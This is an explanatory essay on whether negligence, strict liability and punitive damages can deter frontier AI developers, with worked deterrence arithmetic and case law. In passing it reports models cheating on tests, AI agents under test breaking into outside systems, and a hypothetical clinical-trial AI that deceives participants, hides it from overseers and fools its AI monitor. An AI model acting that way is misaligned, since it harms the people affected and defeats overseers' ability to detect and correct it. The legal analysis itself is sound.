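# Whether negligence lawsuits can deter frontier AI developers before a mass-casualty incident

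## How a negligence suit is supposed to make a company careful

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. Tort law covers harms such as car crashes, botched surgery and exploding boilers. Judges built most of it case by case, and it applies by default to anyone whose conduct puts others at risk, so it can cover a new technology without a new statute. Each US state has its own version. The tort that matters most for AI developers is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them.

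A negligence suit begins after somebody has been hurt, and its immediate purpose is compensation. But a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent some of it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the prospect of court judgments or costly settlements could push AI companies towards safer practices while there is little regulation. People disagree about whether it does this for the few companies building the most capable models, and does it before a disaster.

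### The companies and the harm in question

Those companies are usually called frontier developers. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples. California's SB 53 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definitions.

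The two laws also define "catastrophic risk" the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

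Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original threshold was higher than California's. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that adopted California's figures, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. By the measure the two states now share, a mass-casualty incident is one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people at once.

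A single injured person can sue for negligence. These thresholds apply only to the disclosure and reporting duties in the two laws. New York's act preserves existing legal remedies but does not give private citizens a new right to sue over violations of the act itself.

### What the injured person has to prove

A plaintiff in a negligence suit has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. In a slightly extended version of a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, a company's researchers are testing a powerful model and prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and spreads to millions of machines around the world, including some that run a hospital. A patient dies when the hospital's machines fail, and her family sues the developer.

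Duty is easy to establish here. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes that duty to anyone its activities foreseeably endanger, so it doesn't matter that the patient never used the model or agreed to any terms of service.

Breach means that the developer fell short of reasonable care. The family has to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently, perhaps by running the test on machines with no outside connection. The worm's escape alone doesn't prove this, since careful people have accidents too. Courts give a good deal of weight to industry practice, so skipping a precaution that rivals take would weaken the developer's defence. Breaking a safety statute meant to prevent this sort of harm would weaken it further, because many courts treat such a violation as strong or even conclusive evidence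 of negligence. Obeying the rules usually isn't a complete defence, though.

For causation, the family must show that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had taken the missing precaution, and that her death was a foreseeable kind of result. The causal chain is fairly short in this case. If a criminal had asked for the worm, the chain would be longer, and the court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse. Different states might well answer differently, as they have for gun manufacturers after mass shootings. In other cases, such as when a thief uses a model to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI played any part.

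Death and ruined equipment clearly count as damage. But a shop that lost a week's sales because the worm took down its payment provider might recover nothing. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law recognises a duty to guard against purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Losses like the shop's could make up a large part of the worm's total cost, and a self-interested developer can leave out of its planning any harm that no court will make it pay for.

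### Other kinds of liability, and the money

Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Plaintiffs may also try strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. Courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. If a court treated frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, the patient's family would not have to prove breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court conceivably could, but courts rarely add activities to the list. They also typically don't hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once the object is out of its control.

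Products liability, which makes sellers liable for harm from defective products, is partly strict and partly fault-based, and the mix varies by state. A claim over a bottle that left the factory cracked needs no proof of carelessness, but a claim over a bad design often depends on whether a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to asking about negligence. Whether an AI model is a product remains unsettled. Even if it is, these rules generally apply only if someone sold or distributed it. Nobody sold the worm or the model that wrote it, so the patient's family would probably have to sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan sees the same gap where a thief steals a model or a developer uses one only inside the company, and some of the more alarming scenarios for frontier AI start in those ways.

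The usual remedy is compensatory damages, money meant to make up for the victim's medical bills, lost earnings and pain, and in a case like this one, the family's own loss. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but generally only for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, such as going ahead despite knowing of a serious danger.

### The course of a suit

The family's lawyers file a complaint, which sets out what they say happened and why it entitles the family to damages. The developer will normally respond with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the law offers no remedy even if every fact in the complaint is true. Judges often settle questions of duty at this point, before anyone hears evidence, such as whether a developer owes any care to the victim of a user's crime.

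If the case survives, it moves to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A family that knows only that a worm escaped could obtain the test logs and the internal messages about containment. Ramakrishnan expects a plaintiff hurt by an egregious malfunction would usually find enough evidence of carelessness this way to reach a jury. But discovery costs money and adds uncertainty, which lowers the settlement a plaintiff can hope for and may discourage some people from suing.

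Most viable claims settle before judgment. The defendant pays an agreed sum, typically without admitting liability, and no court rules on whether it was careful. The payment can still deter carelessness, but other developers get no ruling that shows them what care requires.

If the parties don't settle, the case can go to trial, where a jury usually decides whether the developer took reasonable care and, if not, how much it owes. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, worries that jurors with no technical training would be judging choices engineers made perhaps ten years earlier in a young and messy field. The losing side can then appeal to a court that looks for legal errors and does not hear the witnesses again. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a case often takes several years from filing to final judgment and can take decades.

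### The arithmetic of deterrence

The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a pier in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker, was holed by the tanker's propeller, and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left twenty-one hours before it broke loose, so nobody knew it was leaking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the company responsible for the barge was itself at fault for the attendant's absence.

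Hand answered with a formula. Let P be the probability that the barge breaks away, L the severity of the injury if it does, and B the burden of adequate precautions. Liability depends on whether B is less than P times L. Hand put no figures into the formula. He held that in such a busy harbour the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Juries today are told about "reasonable care" and seldom hear the formula, but Fathom lists the same considerations among those courts use: how likely the harm was, how severe it was, and how burdensome the precaution would have been.

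Read literally, the formula sets the cost of a precaution against the whole of the expected harm. That asks too much, since few precautions remove a risk entirely. The usual modern reading compares the cost with the *drop* in expected harm that the precaution brings. If P0 is the probability of the accident without the precaution and P1 the probability with it, reasonable care requires the precaution when

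B < (P0 − P1) × L

Take a developer whose model carries a 1% risk of an accident that would do $40 billion in harm. The expected harm is $400 million. A safety measure that costs $100 million would halve the risk, which saves society $200 million in expectation, so reasonable care requires it. (Hand's own wording would demand the measure even at a price of $300 million. The modern reading would not.)

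The company's private calculation has one more term. Most of that $200 million would go to people outside the company, who would otherwise have suffered the harm. A company that cares only about its own money gains just the damages it avoids paying. Write q for its chance of having to pay when its carelessness does harm. The company takes the precaution when

B < q × (P0 − P1) × L

If the company expects courts to hold it liable only a quarter of the time, the measure saves it $50 million in expected damages and costs $100 million, so the company skips it. The problem is the low chance of having to pay, not the legal standard, since a court that heard all the evidence would find the company negligent. The measure would be worth buying only if the company put its chance of paying above one half.

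A figure as low as a quarter doesn't require extreme assumptions. Suppose the victims have a 70% chance of succeeding at each of four steps: finding out that an AI system was involved, getting past the motion to dismiss, proving breach, and then proving causation. Their chance of succeeding at all four is 24%. Strict liability would remove the need to prove breach and raise the figure to about 34%, which would make the measure worth $69 million to the company. That still isn't enough. Punitive damages could make up the difference. If a losing defendant had to pay four times the harm, a one-in-four chance of losing would bring the expected saving back to $200 million, provided the company could pay $160 billion.

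The condition is a simplification. It assumes that a careless company pays only for accidents the missing measure would have prevented, as the causation element requires. In practice, a court may not be able to tell those accidents from the ones that would have happened anyway, so a careless company might pay for both. A company that took the measure would still owe nothing, so in the example the saving from taking care would double to $100 million, exactly the measure's price. Legal fees and bad publicity add to the pressure, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the threat of a long lawsuit can shape behaviour by itself. But the real cost of a precaution may be well above its budget if it delays a release while competitors go ahead.

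The 1% is probably the least certain number, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. Deterrence also depends on how large managers believe the risk is. If they believe it is 0.1%, halving it saves them only $20 million in expected damages, even if they are certain they would have to pay.

### Four views

Much of the disagreement over AI liability is about how far the law can change these quantities. Gabriel Weil, whose case for strict liability Ramakrishnan disputes, and some other legal scholars think stricter liability, with larger punitive damages, could make developers careful enough to avert a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues think lawsuits help, but that prevention must depend mainly on rules that apply before any harm occurs, partly because no court can collect more than a company has. Others would limit liability because they think juries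 judging in hindsight may punish sensible decisions and frighten companies away from useful products. Some doubt that the threat of a lawsuit changes much, and expect companies and legislators to act only after a disaster.

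## What would count as negligence at a frontier AI developer

When a patient sues a surgeon, other surgeons who have done the same operation can tell the jury what a careful surgeon does. Similar witnesses would be hard to find for a frontier AI case, because only a few companies train these models, they keep much of their safety work private, and their methods change within months. A court would have to piece together the standard of care from several imperfect sources.

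### Where the standard would come from

Courts usually start with custom, meaning what other companies in the industry do. Breaking with custom hurts a defendant more than following it helps. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have sent them to shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners didn't supply one, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, because a receiver was cheap and because he thought a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as precedent that custom can't override reasonable practice.

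Hand also pointed out that the tug owners had no settled custom about radios. Some supplied them, and he was prepared to say that those owners were right and the others lax. On that reasoning, if even one rival takes a precaution, a plaintiff can use that as evidence that the precaution was possible and that a competitor could afford it. One candidate is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a company and monitors its safety practices. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having them, and *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, describes a later announcement that OpenAI would allow at least some form of them. If a third developer had none when an accident happened, it would have to explain why.

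Differences in how models behave are harder to use as evidence of negligence. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker of independent tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases, against 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures suggest that a much lower rate was achievable, but they don't show which precaution achieved it or what it cost. The plaintiff has to identify a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a special penalty for cases where the plaintiff can identify one. If a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe, lacked a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, and plausibly would have avoided the harm with it, the developer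 would owe extra damages and its officers and directors would be personally liable.

Voluntary standards are another source. The best known in the US is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Kierans and colleagues argue that it could influence a negligence suit as a description of what reasonable developers do. Their argument rests on general negligence law and seems plausible, but the framework mostly describes how to organise risk management and doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Kierans and colleagues want NIST to add, among other things, a requirement to document risk trade-offs and the reasons for them, so that a company can't satisfy the framework by ticking boxes.

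Courts commonly let a jury hear that a defendant broke its own safety rules, but most don't treat those rules as the legal standard, partly because that would penalise companies for setting strict ones. California's SB 53 helps plaintiffs by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that breaks a promise in its framework may also be breaking a statute. Developers can reduce their legal risk by promising little. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine AI companies, reviewers found that published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear lines of authority.

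Many developers have publicly promised governments that they will guard against models that commit fraud and similar wrongs. Ramakrishnan argues that courts could hold them to these promises by recognising a duty of care to people who lose only money, whom negligence law usually does not protect.

### From testing to the first warning

A developer's most obvious duty before release is to test for the dangers a reasonable developer would expect. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-4o, the model at issue in a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The court filing that Ramakrishnan quotes says the model passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health. A jury would still want to know whether those tests could have caught the failure in question, and whether a bad result would have stopped the release. The institute's reviewers doubted that a bad result would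 stop a release at xAI, where they found no procedure connecting a breached danger threshold to the decision to deploy.

Somebody may try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy without the developer's safeguards. Lawsuits over data breaches are a fairly close parallel. Plaintiffs in those cases often allege failures such as missing firewalls, known vulnerabilities that the company ignored, and inadequate encryption, according to Fathom. The thief's crime wouldn't necessarily excuse the developer, since the precautions are meant to prevent theft. Kierans and colleagues draw the same lesson from nuclear power, where an operator that neglects security remains liable for harm that third parties cause. But reasonable care doesn't require perfect security, so a developer that lost its weights to a capable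 foreign intelligence service might persuade a jury that no affordable defence would have stopped the theft.

When a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, the issue is whether the release was reasonable. Ramakrishnan notes that an open model with dangerous hacking skills might help defenders more than attackers. A jury can take that benefit into account.

Industry custom is least helpful for judging how developers use their own AI systems internally, because outsiders rarely see that use. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may run their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with broad permissions, to speed up their own research. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use and credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its safety framework, so at least one large developer has put the precaution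 in writing. A developer would also struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable after the intrusions of 2026, when AI agents undergoing tests broke into outside organisations' systems.

After release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can see what users ask and how the model answers. Ramakrishnan imagines a case in which a user kills himself with the help of information from a model, and the developer hadn't installed readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. Several developers now have such monitoring. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should perhaps set a high bar for letting these claims reach a jury, but should not rule them out. Kierans and colleagues add a duty, drawn from cybersecurity, to patch flaws once they are discovered. A developer that has published its model's weights can't fully do that because it doesn't control the copies,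 and a plaintiff could argue that it should have tested the model more before publishing them.

Warnings can change the answer at any of these stages. A risk that managers reasonably put at 0.1% may look more like 5% once a safety researcher has reproduced the failure, and a precaution that wasn't worth its cost at 0.1% may be well worth it at 5%. Ignoring the warning could also expose the company to punitive damages. Much would then depend on who had the authority to stop a deployment. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. Written warnings are also some of the best evidence a plaintiff can find in discovery, so a company that cares only about money has a reason not to look for problems.

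### The companies' record

The Future of Life Institute's grades are the broadest recent comparison of how developers behave. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence up to June 3 from public documents and a company survey, and organised it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven AI and governance experts graded the companies in each domain, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists overall grades of C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a fail for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Companies did worst in "existential safety", which covers their plans for keeping extremely capable systems under control. The best grade in that domain was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F, according to the institute's summary.

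There are good reasons to be careful with these grades. The institute is an advocacy group, best known in this field for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and some of its reviewers campaign for regulation. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. They mix technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, so a company that tests well but publishes little could score badly. After the previous edition, in December 2025, xAI sent Reuters what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies," and Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced.

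Whether a company has published its safety documents is easier to check. The institute advised four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish a full safety framework. Some larger developers have released models before the safety report, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's limits and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model. Neither episode proves that the company skipped tests, but a plaintiff's lawyer would ask why Google had already opened an "experimental" model to the public.

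The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to set danger limits. Anthropic's change was the most conspicuous because other companies had modeled their frameworks on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would determine how fast the field moved, and the world could become less safe. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. The Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the change,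 though it still ranked the company first and credited it with a commitment to outside audits.

### How a weaker norm lowers the standard

Anthropic's argument may be sound strategy, but in court it would be an argument from industry custom that no reasonable developer pauses when its rivals won't. Before the change, a plaintiff could have told a jury that leading companies regarded an unconditional pause as responsible practice. Now the defence can call witnesses to testify that none of the four companies regards it that way. The old policies would still help the plaintiff show that the companies once thought such a pause feasible, but that is much weaker than showing that a rival would have paused.

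*The T.J. Hooper* lets a court find that a whole industry is too lax, but Hand could easily compare the price of a cheap radio with the loss of a barge. A frontier developer that paused for several months could lose billions of dollars in revenue and perhaps its lead. Jurors who might well condemn an entire industry for skipping a $50,000 test would probably hesitate to condemn it for refusing to stop work, especially if experts disagreed about how much a pause would have reduced the risk. The erosion of custom therefore matters most for expensive precautions, which include some of the precautions against catastrophe.

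A weaker norm could substantially reduce deterrence. In the earlier example, victims had a 24% chance of making the developer pay. If a weaker norm cut their chance of proving breach from 70% to 40%, that overall chance would fall to 13.7%. A safety measure that prevented $200 million in expected harm would then save the developer about $27 million in expected damages instead of $48 million, even though the danger to everyone else would be the same.

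Industry norms can also become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the SI Force, the White House body for advanced AI, set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. If most of them comply, a developer without an auditor will be departing from the industry norm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a similarly mixed pattern for AI in general, with safety benchmarks and company policies spreading unevenly and more slowly than the technology.

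### Whether release can itself be negligent

All of this assumes that the plaintiff can name something the developer should have done. Suppose a developer takes every known precaution and releases a model, which then causes a disaster in a way that nobody knows how to prevent. Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law fails in such a case. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), he expected courts to ask whether a developer had used established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system at all. In a July 2026 manuscript, he also argued that when scientists can't yet predict or prevent a model's behaviour, a court has no reasonable precaution to point to.

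This rests on a distinction between care and activity. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shop because it's prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but if he drives carefully, few judges would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. Strict liability would make him pay for any accident on those extra miles, so he would have to decide whether the view was worth it. For Weil, releasing a frontier model is like choosing to drive, and negligence law covers only how carefully the developer releases it.

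Ramakrishnan disagrees. He thinks it is at least as natural to call the release of a dangerous model a careless way of developing AI, and says that courts can in any case find an activity unreasonable as a whole. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people couldn't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. The woman lost because the risk was very small. Ramakrishnan adds that society tolerates scenic drives but hasn't agreed to tolerate the release of AI systems that nobody can control. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors simply decide what a reasonably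 careful person would have done. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it told them it had released a model knowing it couldn't reduce a serious danger. He found no case in which a developer had defended a model's dangerous behaviour by calling it impossible to predict or prevent.

Ramakrishnan seems to be right that the law allows such a claim, but it is less clear that it would often succeed. *Lance* concerned drugs that nobody should take, whereas millions of people find frontier models useful. Ramakrishnan himself accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims that merely making a product was negligent. So far developers have had the more attractive defence that they tested carefully, so it isn't surprising that they haven't yet argued that a failure was unpreventable.

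Even if a court were willing to judge whether the release itself was negligent, the public would still bear some of the risk. Suppose that after every known precaution, a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $500 million. On Hand's reasoning, the release is negligent if society gains only $300 million from it. If society gains $2 billion, the release is reasonable, and the developer owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Strict liability would make the developer liable in both cases, up to the limit of what it could pay. Under negligence, jurors would also have to estimate both the benefit and the probability of disaster, and small changes in the estimated probability could reverse the verdict.

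### When the model's behaviour is the evidence

For some failures, Ramakrishnan would not require the plaintiff to show what the developer did wrong. He starts from the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, even though nobody saw how it happened. Many states apply a similar rule in products liability when a product plainly malfunctions.

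His malfunction doctrine would extend this to AI models. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way would have enough evidence of breach to reach the jury, without expert testimony or internal documents. The jury could infer carelessness but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. In either version, the plaintiff would still have to prove causation.

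The outcome then depends on what counts as a malfunction. One version of the traditional rule applies when the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, so it fits poorly when users write the prompts. Ramakrishnan proposes two other tests. Courts could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person had done it, or whether it violated a clear safety expectation held by its users or other people. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would probably count as malfunctioning under both tests.

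The doctrine would save plaintiffs money and help with a shortage of qualified witnesses. Many of the people best qualified to explain a frontier developer's mistakes have worked for one, and may still have shares in it or friends there. Independent testing organisations need the companies' permission to examine their models, so they have reason to avoid offending the companies. One objection is that plaintiffs who can win without investigating a developer's conduct will investigate less, so the public will learn less about how developers behave. Ramakrishnan replies that lawyers will still investigate because punitive damages depend on showing how badly a company acted. He notes that the first complaints against OpenAI already allege that it rushed its safety testing.

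A more serious difficulty is that a single failure may not prove negligence. Ramakrishnan reasons that an egregious malfunction means the developer either missed a highly significant risk that it should have found or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But even a careful developer could release a model that fails once in 100 million conversations. Over a billion conversations it would fail about ten times, and some of those failures may be terrible. Jurors who heard only about one failure might find it hard to believe that the developer was careful. That is one reason to prefer the weaker version, in which the developer isn't presumed negligent and can answer with its overall failure rate.

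If the doctrine raised victims' chance of proving breach from 70% to 90%, their overall chance in the earlier example would rise from 24% to 31%. The doctrine would help most where the model itself plainly does something outrageous, such as launching a cyberattack nobody asked for. It would do little for the victims of a criminal who stole the weights or assembled a weapon from a series of answers that each looked harmless. Those victims would still have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done.

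## The view that stricter liability could deter a catastrophe

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would make carelessness easier to prove, while Gabriel Weil, who teaches at Touro Law, would remove the need to prove it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability should be the main way society controls the risks of frontier AI, with regulation and subsidies filling the gaps. When a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a disaster, he also wants the developer to pay for that risk, even though the disaster never happened.

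### A cost that falls on outsiders

Weil starts from negative externalities, the harms a developer can leave out of its own calculations because they fall on other people. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth about $50 billion to the company. If each of eight billion lives counts for $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the expected loss of life is $80 billion, before counting future generations.

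The textbook remedy is to charge the company for the risk it creates. A tax works well for carbon dioxide, because every ton does about the same damage and tons are easy to measure. Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax, but he doubts that a similar tax would suit AI. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in danger, and a tax on size wouldn't reward the developer that had spent more on safety. However, harm from AI is often easier to trace to a company than harm from carbon dioxide. A hospital may well find out whose model shut down its machines, whereas no one can trace a flood to a particular source of exhaust.

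He also thinks developers know more than regulators about how to reduce the danger, but that even developers don't know enough. Regulators can only require precautions that already exist. A developer that expects to pay for whatever harm its model does has a reason to look for new precautions, and to hold the model back, perhaps for six months, until researchers have better tools for understanding how it works inside.

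Weil argues that negligence law gives a developer no reason to fund further safety research once it has taken every established precaution. Suppose its model still has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion in harm, and a $2 million research project would halve that risk. The project would reduce the developer's expected damages by $5 million under strict liability, but by nothing under negligence. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

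Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil replies that a company charged for its real risks would give up only projects whose risks outweigh their benefits, and that governments should directly subsidise any wider benefits of AI that developers can't charge for. But without that subsidy, strict liability could also stop projects whose benefits to society outweigh their risks. For example, a model might carry $500 million in expected harm and bring society $2 billion in benefits, of which the developer captures only $300 million. Under strict liability, the developer would drop the model unless it received a subsidy of at least $200 million, and society would lose $1.5 billion in net benefits if it did.

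### Punitive damages for a near miss

Strict liability alone doesn't adequately deter the very largest harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and compensation for a million deaths would probably bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, so liability for any further deaths would add no deterrence. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay earlier, after near misses in which a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. The developer would pay punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe as well as compensation for the actual harm.

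His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining. It hides this from its human overseers and fools a less capable but more trusted AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue. Nobody wanted the system to behave like this, and the people who deployed it couldn't have been confident that the deception would stop at one trial. A system with larger goals might have behaved well until it had the chance to do something much worse.

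Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion in harm on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, which the developer owes as punitive damages. Each participant therefore receives $20 million on top of the $100,000. If the developer had halved the chance of catastrophe before deployment, it would have owed $1 billion less.

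The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the total expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, which is $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm that the company could compensate. If a participant lost $100,000 and CT is $10 million, the participant gets 1% of N, or $20 million.

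The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity, which equals 1 if precautions that halve this plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms. Suppose half the expected small harms come from deceiving patients, with an elasticity of 1, and half come from arithmetic errors in their doses, with an elasticity of 0 because preventing those errors would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. The average is then 0.5. The deceived patients would share all the punitive damages, and the patients harmed by dosing errors would get only compensation.

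### If the near miss might not happen, or nobody sues

The $2 billion award is the right size only if the accident was certain to happen and its victims were certain to win. Suppose the system had just a one-in-ten chance of harming trial participants in this way when the company deployed it. The company would then expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it imposed on everyone else. To make up for that, the award would have to be $20 billion, or $200 million per participant.

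The victims might also lose. In the earlier example, they had about a 34% chance of succeeding under strict liability. If that applied here too, the award would have to be nearly $60 billion. In general, if p is the chance that the near miss occurs and w is the chance that its victims sue and win, the total award should be

N / (p × w)

Weil's formula can account for p, and so make the company pay for the whole risk, only if CT means the harm expected at deployment. He does define CT as *expected* harm, and at deployment a 10% chance of $10 million in harm was worth $1 million. Each participant's loss is then a tenth of CT, and the formula gives the required $200 million apiece. Later in the same post, however, he suggests estimating CT from the compensable harm the system has actually done, since its owner will presumably withdraw it. That figure is $10 million, which brings the total award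 back down to $2 billion.

The formula has no term for w, although Weil accepts the reason for including one. He draws on the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for a wrongdoer's chance of escaping liability. He said on the AXRP podcast that if only one victim in 10,000 sued, punitive damages might have to cover the harm to the others.

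Larger awards help only while the company can pay them. According to Weil in *Your AI Breaks It?*, if there are 1,000 near misses for each uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss. If there are only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. He understands that the largest existing insurance policies cover about $10 billion, though his original paper assumed the limit could be as high as $1 trillion. If $10 billion is the most anyone can collect, deterring a $1 trillion catastrophe takes 100 near misses per catastrophe, or about 290 if victims win only 34% of the time. In the clinical-trial example, the near miss would need to have been at least 20% likely, or 58% if victims often lose. A developer with large assets of its own could pay more, which would lower these thresholds.

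### What courts allow

The company in the clinical-trial example probably believed its system was safe, so under current law it would owe no punitive damages, which require malice or recklessness. Weil thinks this requirement doesn't suit deterrence, because compensation can be too low to deter even when nobody meant any harm. He concedes that many people see punitive damages as society's way of condemning bad conduct, and that punishing a careful company seems wrong to them. Courts didn't adopt Polinsky and Shavell's argument, and Weil told AXRP not to expect them to adopt his. He thinks treating frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous would be a much smaller step for courts, but he doesn't expect that by default either.

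The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a couple had won $145 million in punitive damages and $1 million in compensation from their insurer. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award and said that few awards with a ratio of punitive damages to compensation much above single digits would satisfy due process. Weil's ratio is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the trial participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages, which is 4.5% of the $2 billion. The Court added that when compensation is already substantial, the limit might be 1 to 1, which would reduce the punitive damages to $10 million.

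The cap weakens deterrence by more than those figures suggest. If the developer halved the chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, an uncapped award would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion. A capped award would stay at $90 million until the chance of catastrophe dropped below 0.009%. Above that level, the developer has a reason to avoid the accident that leads to a lawsuit, but the punitive damages give it no further reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

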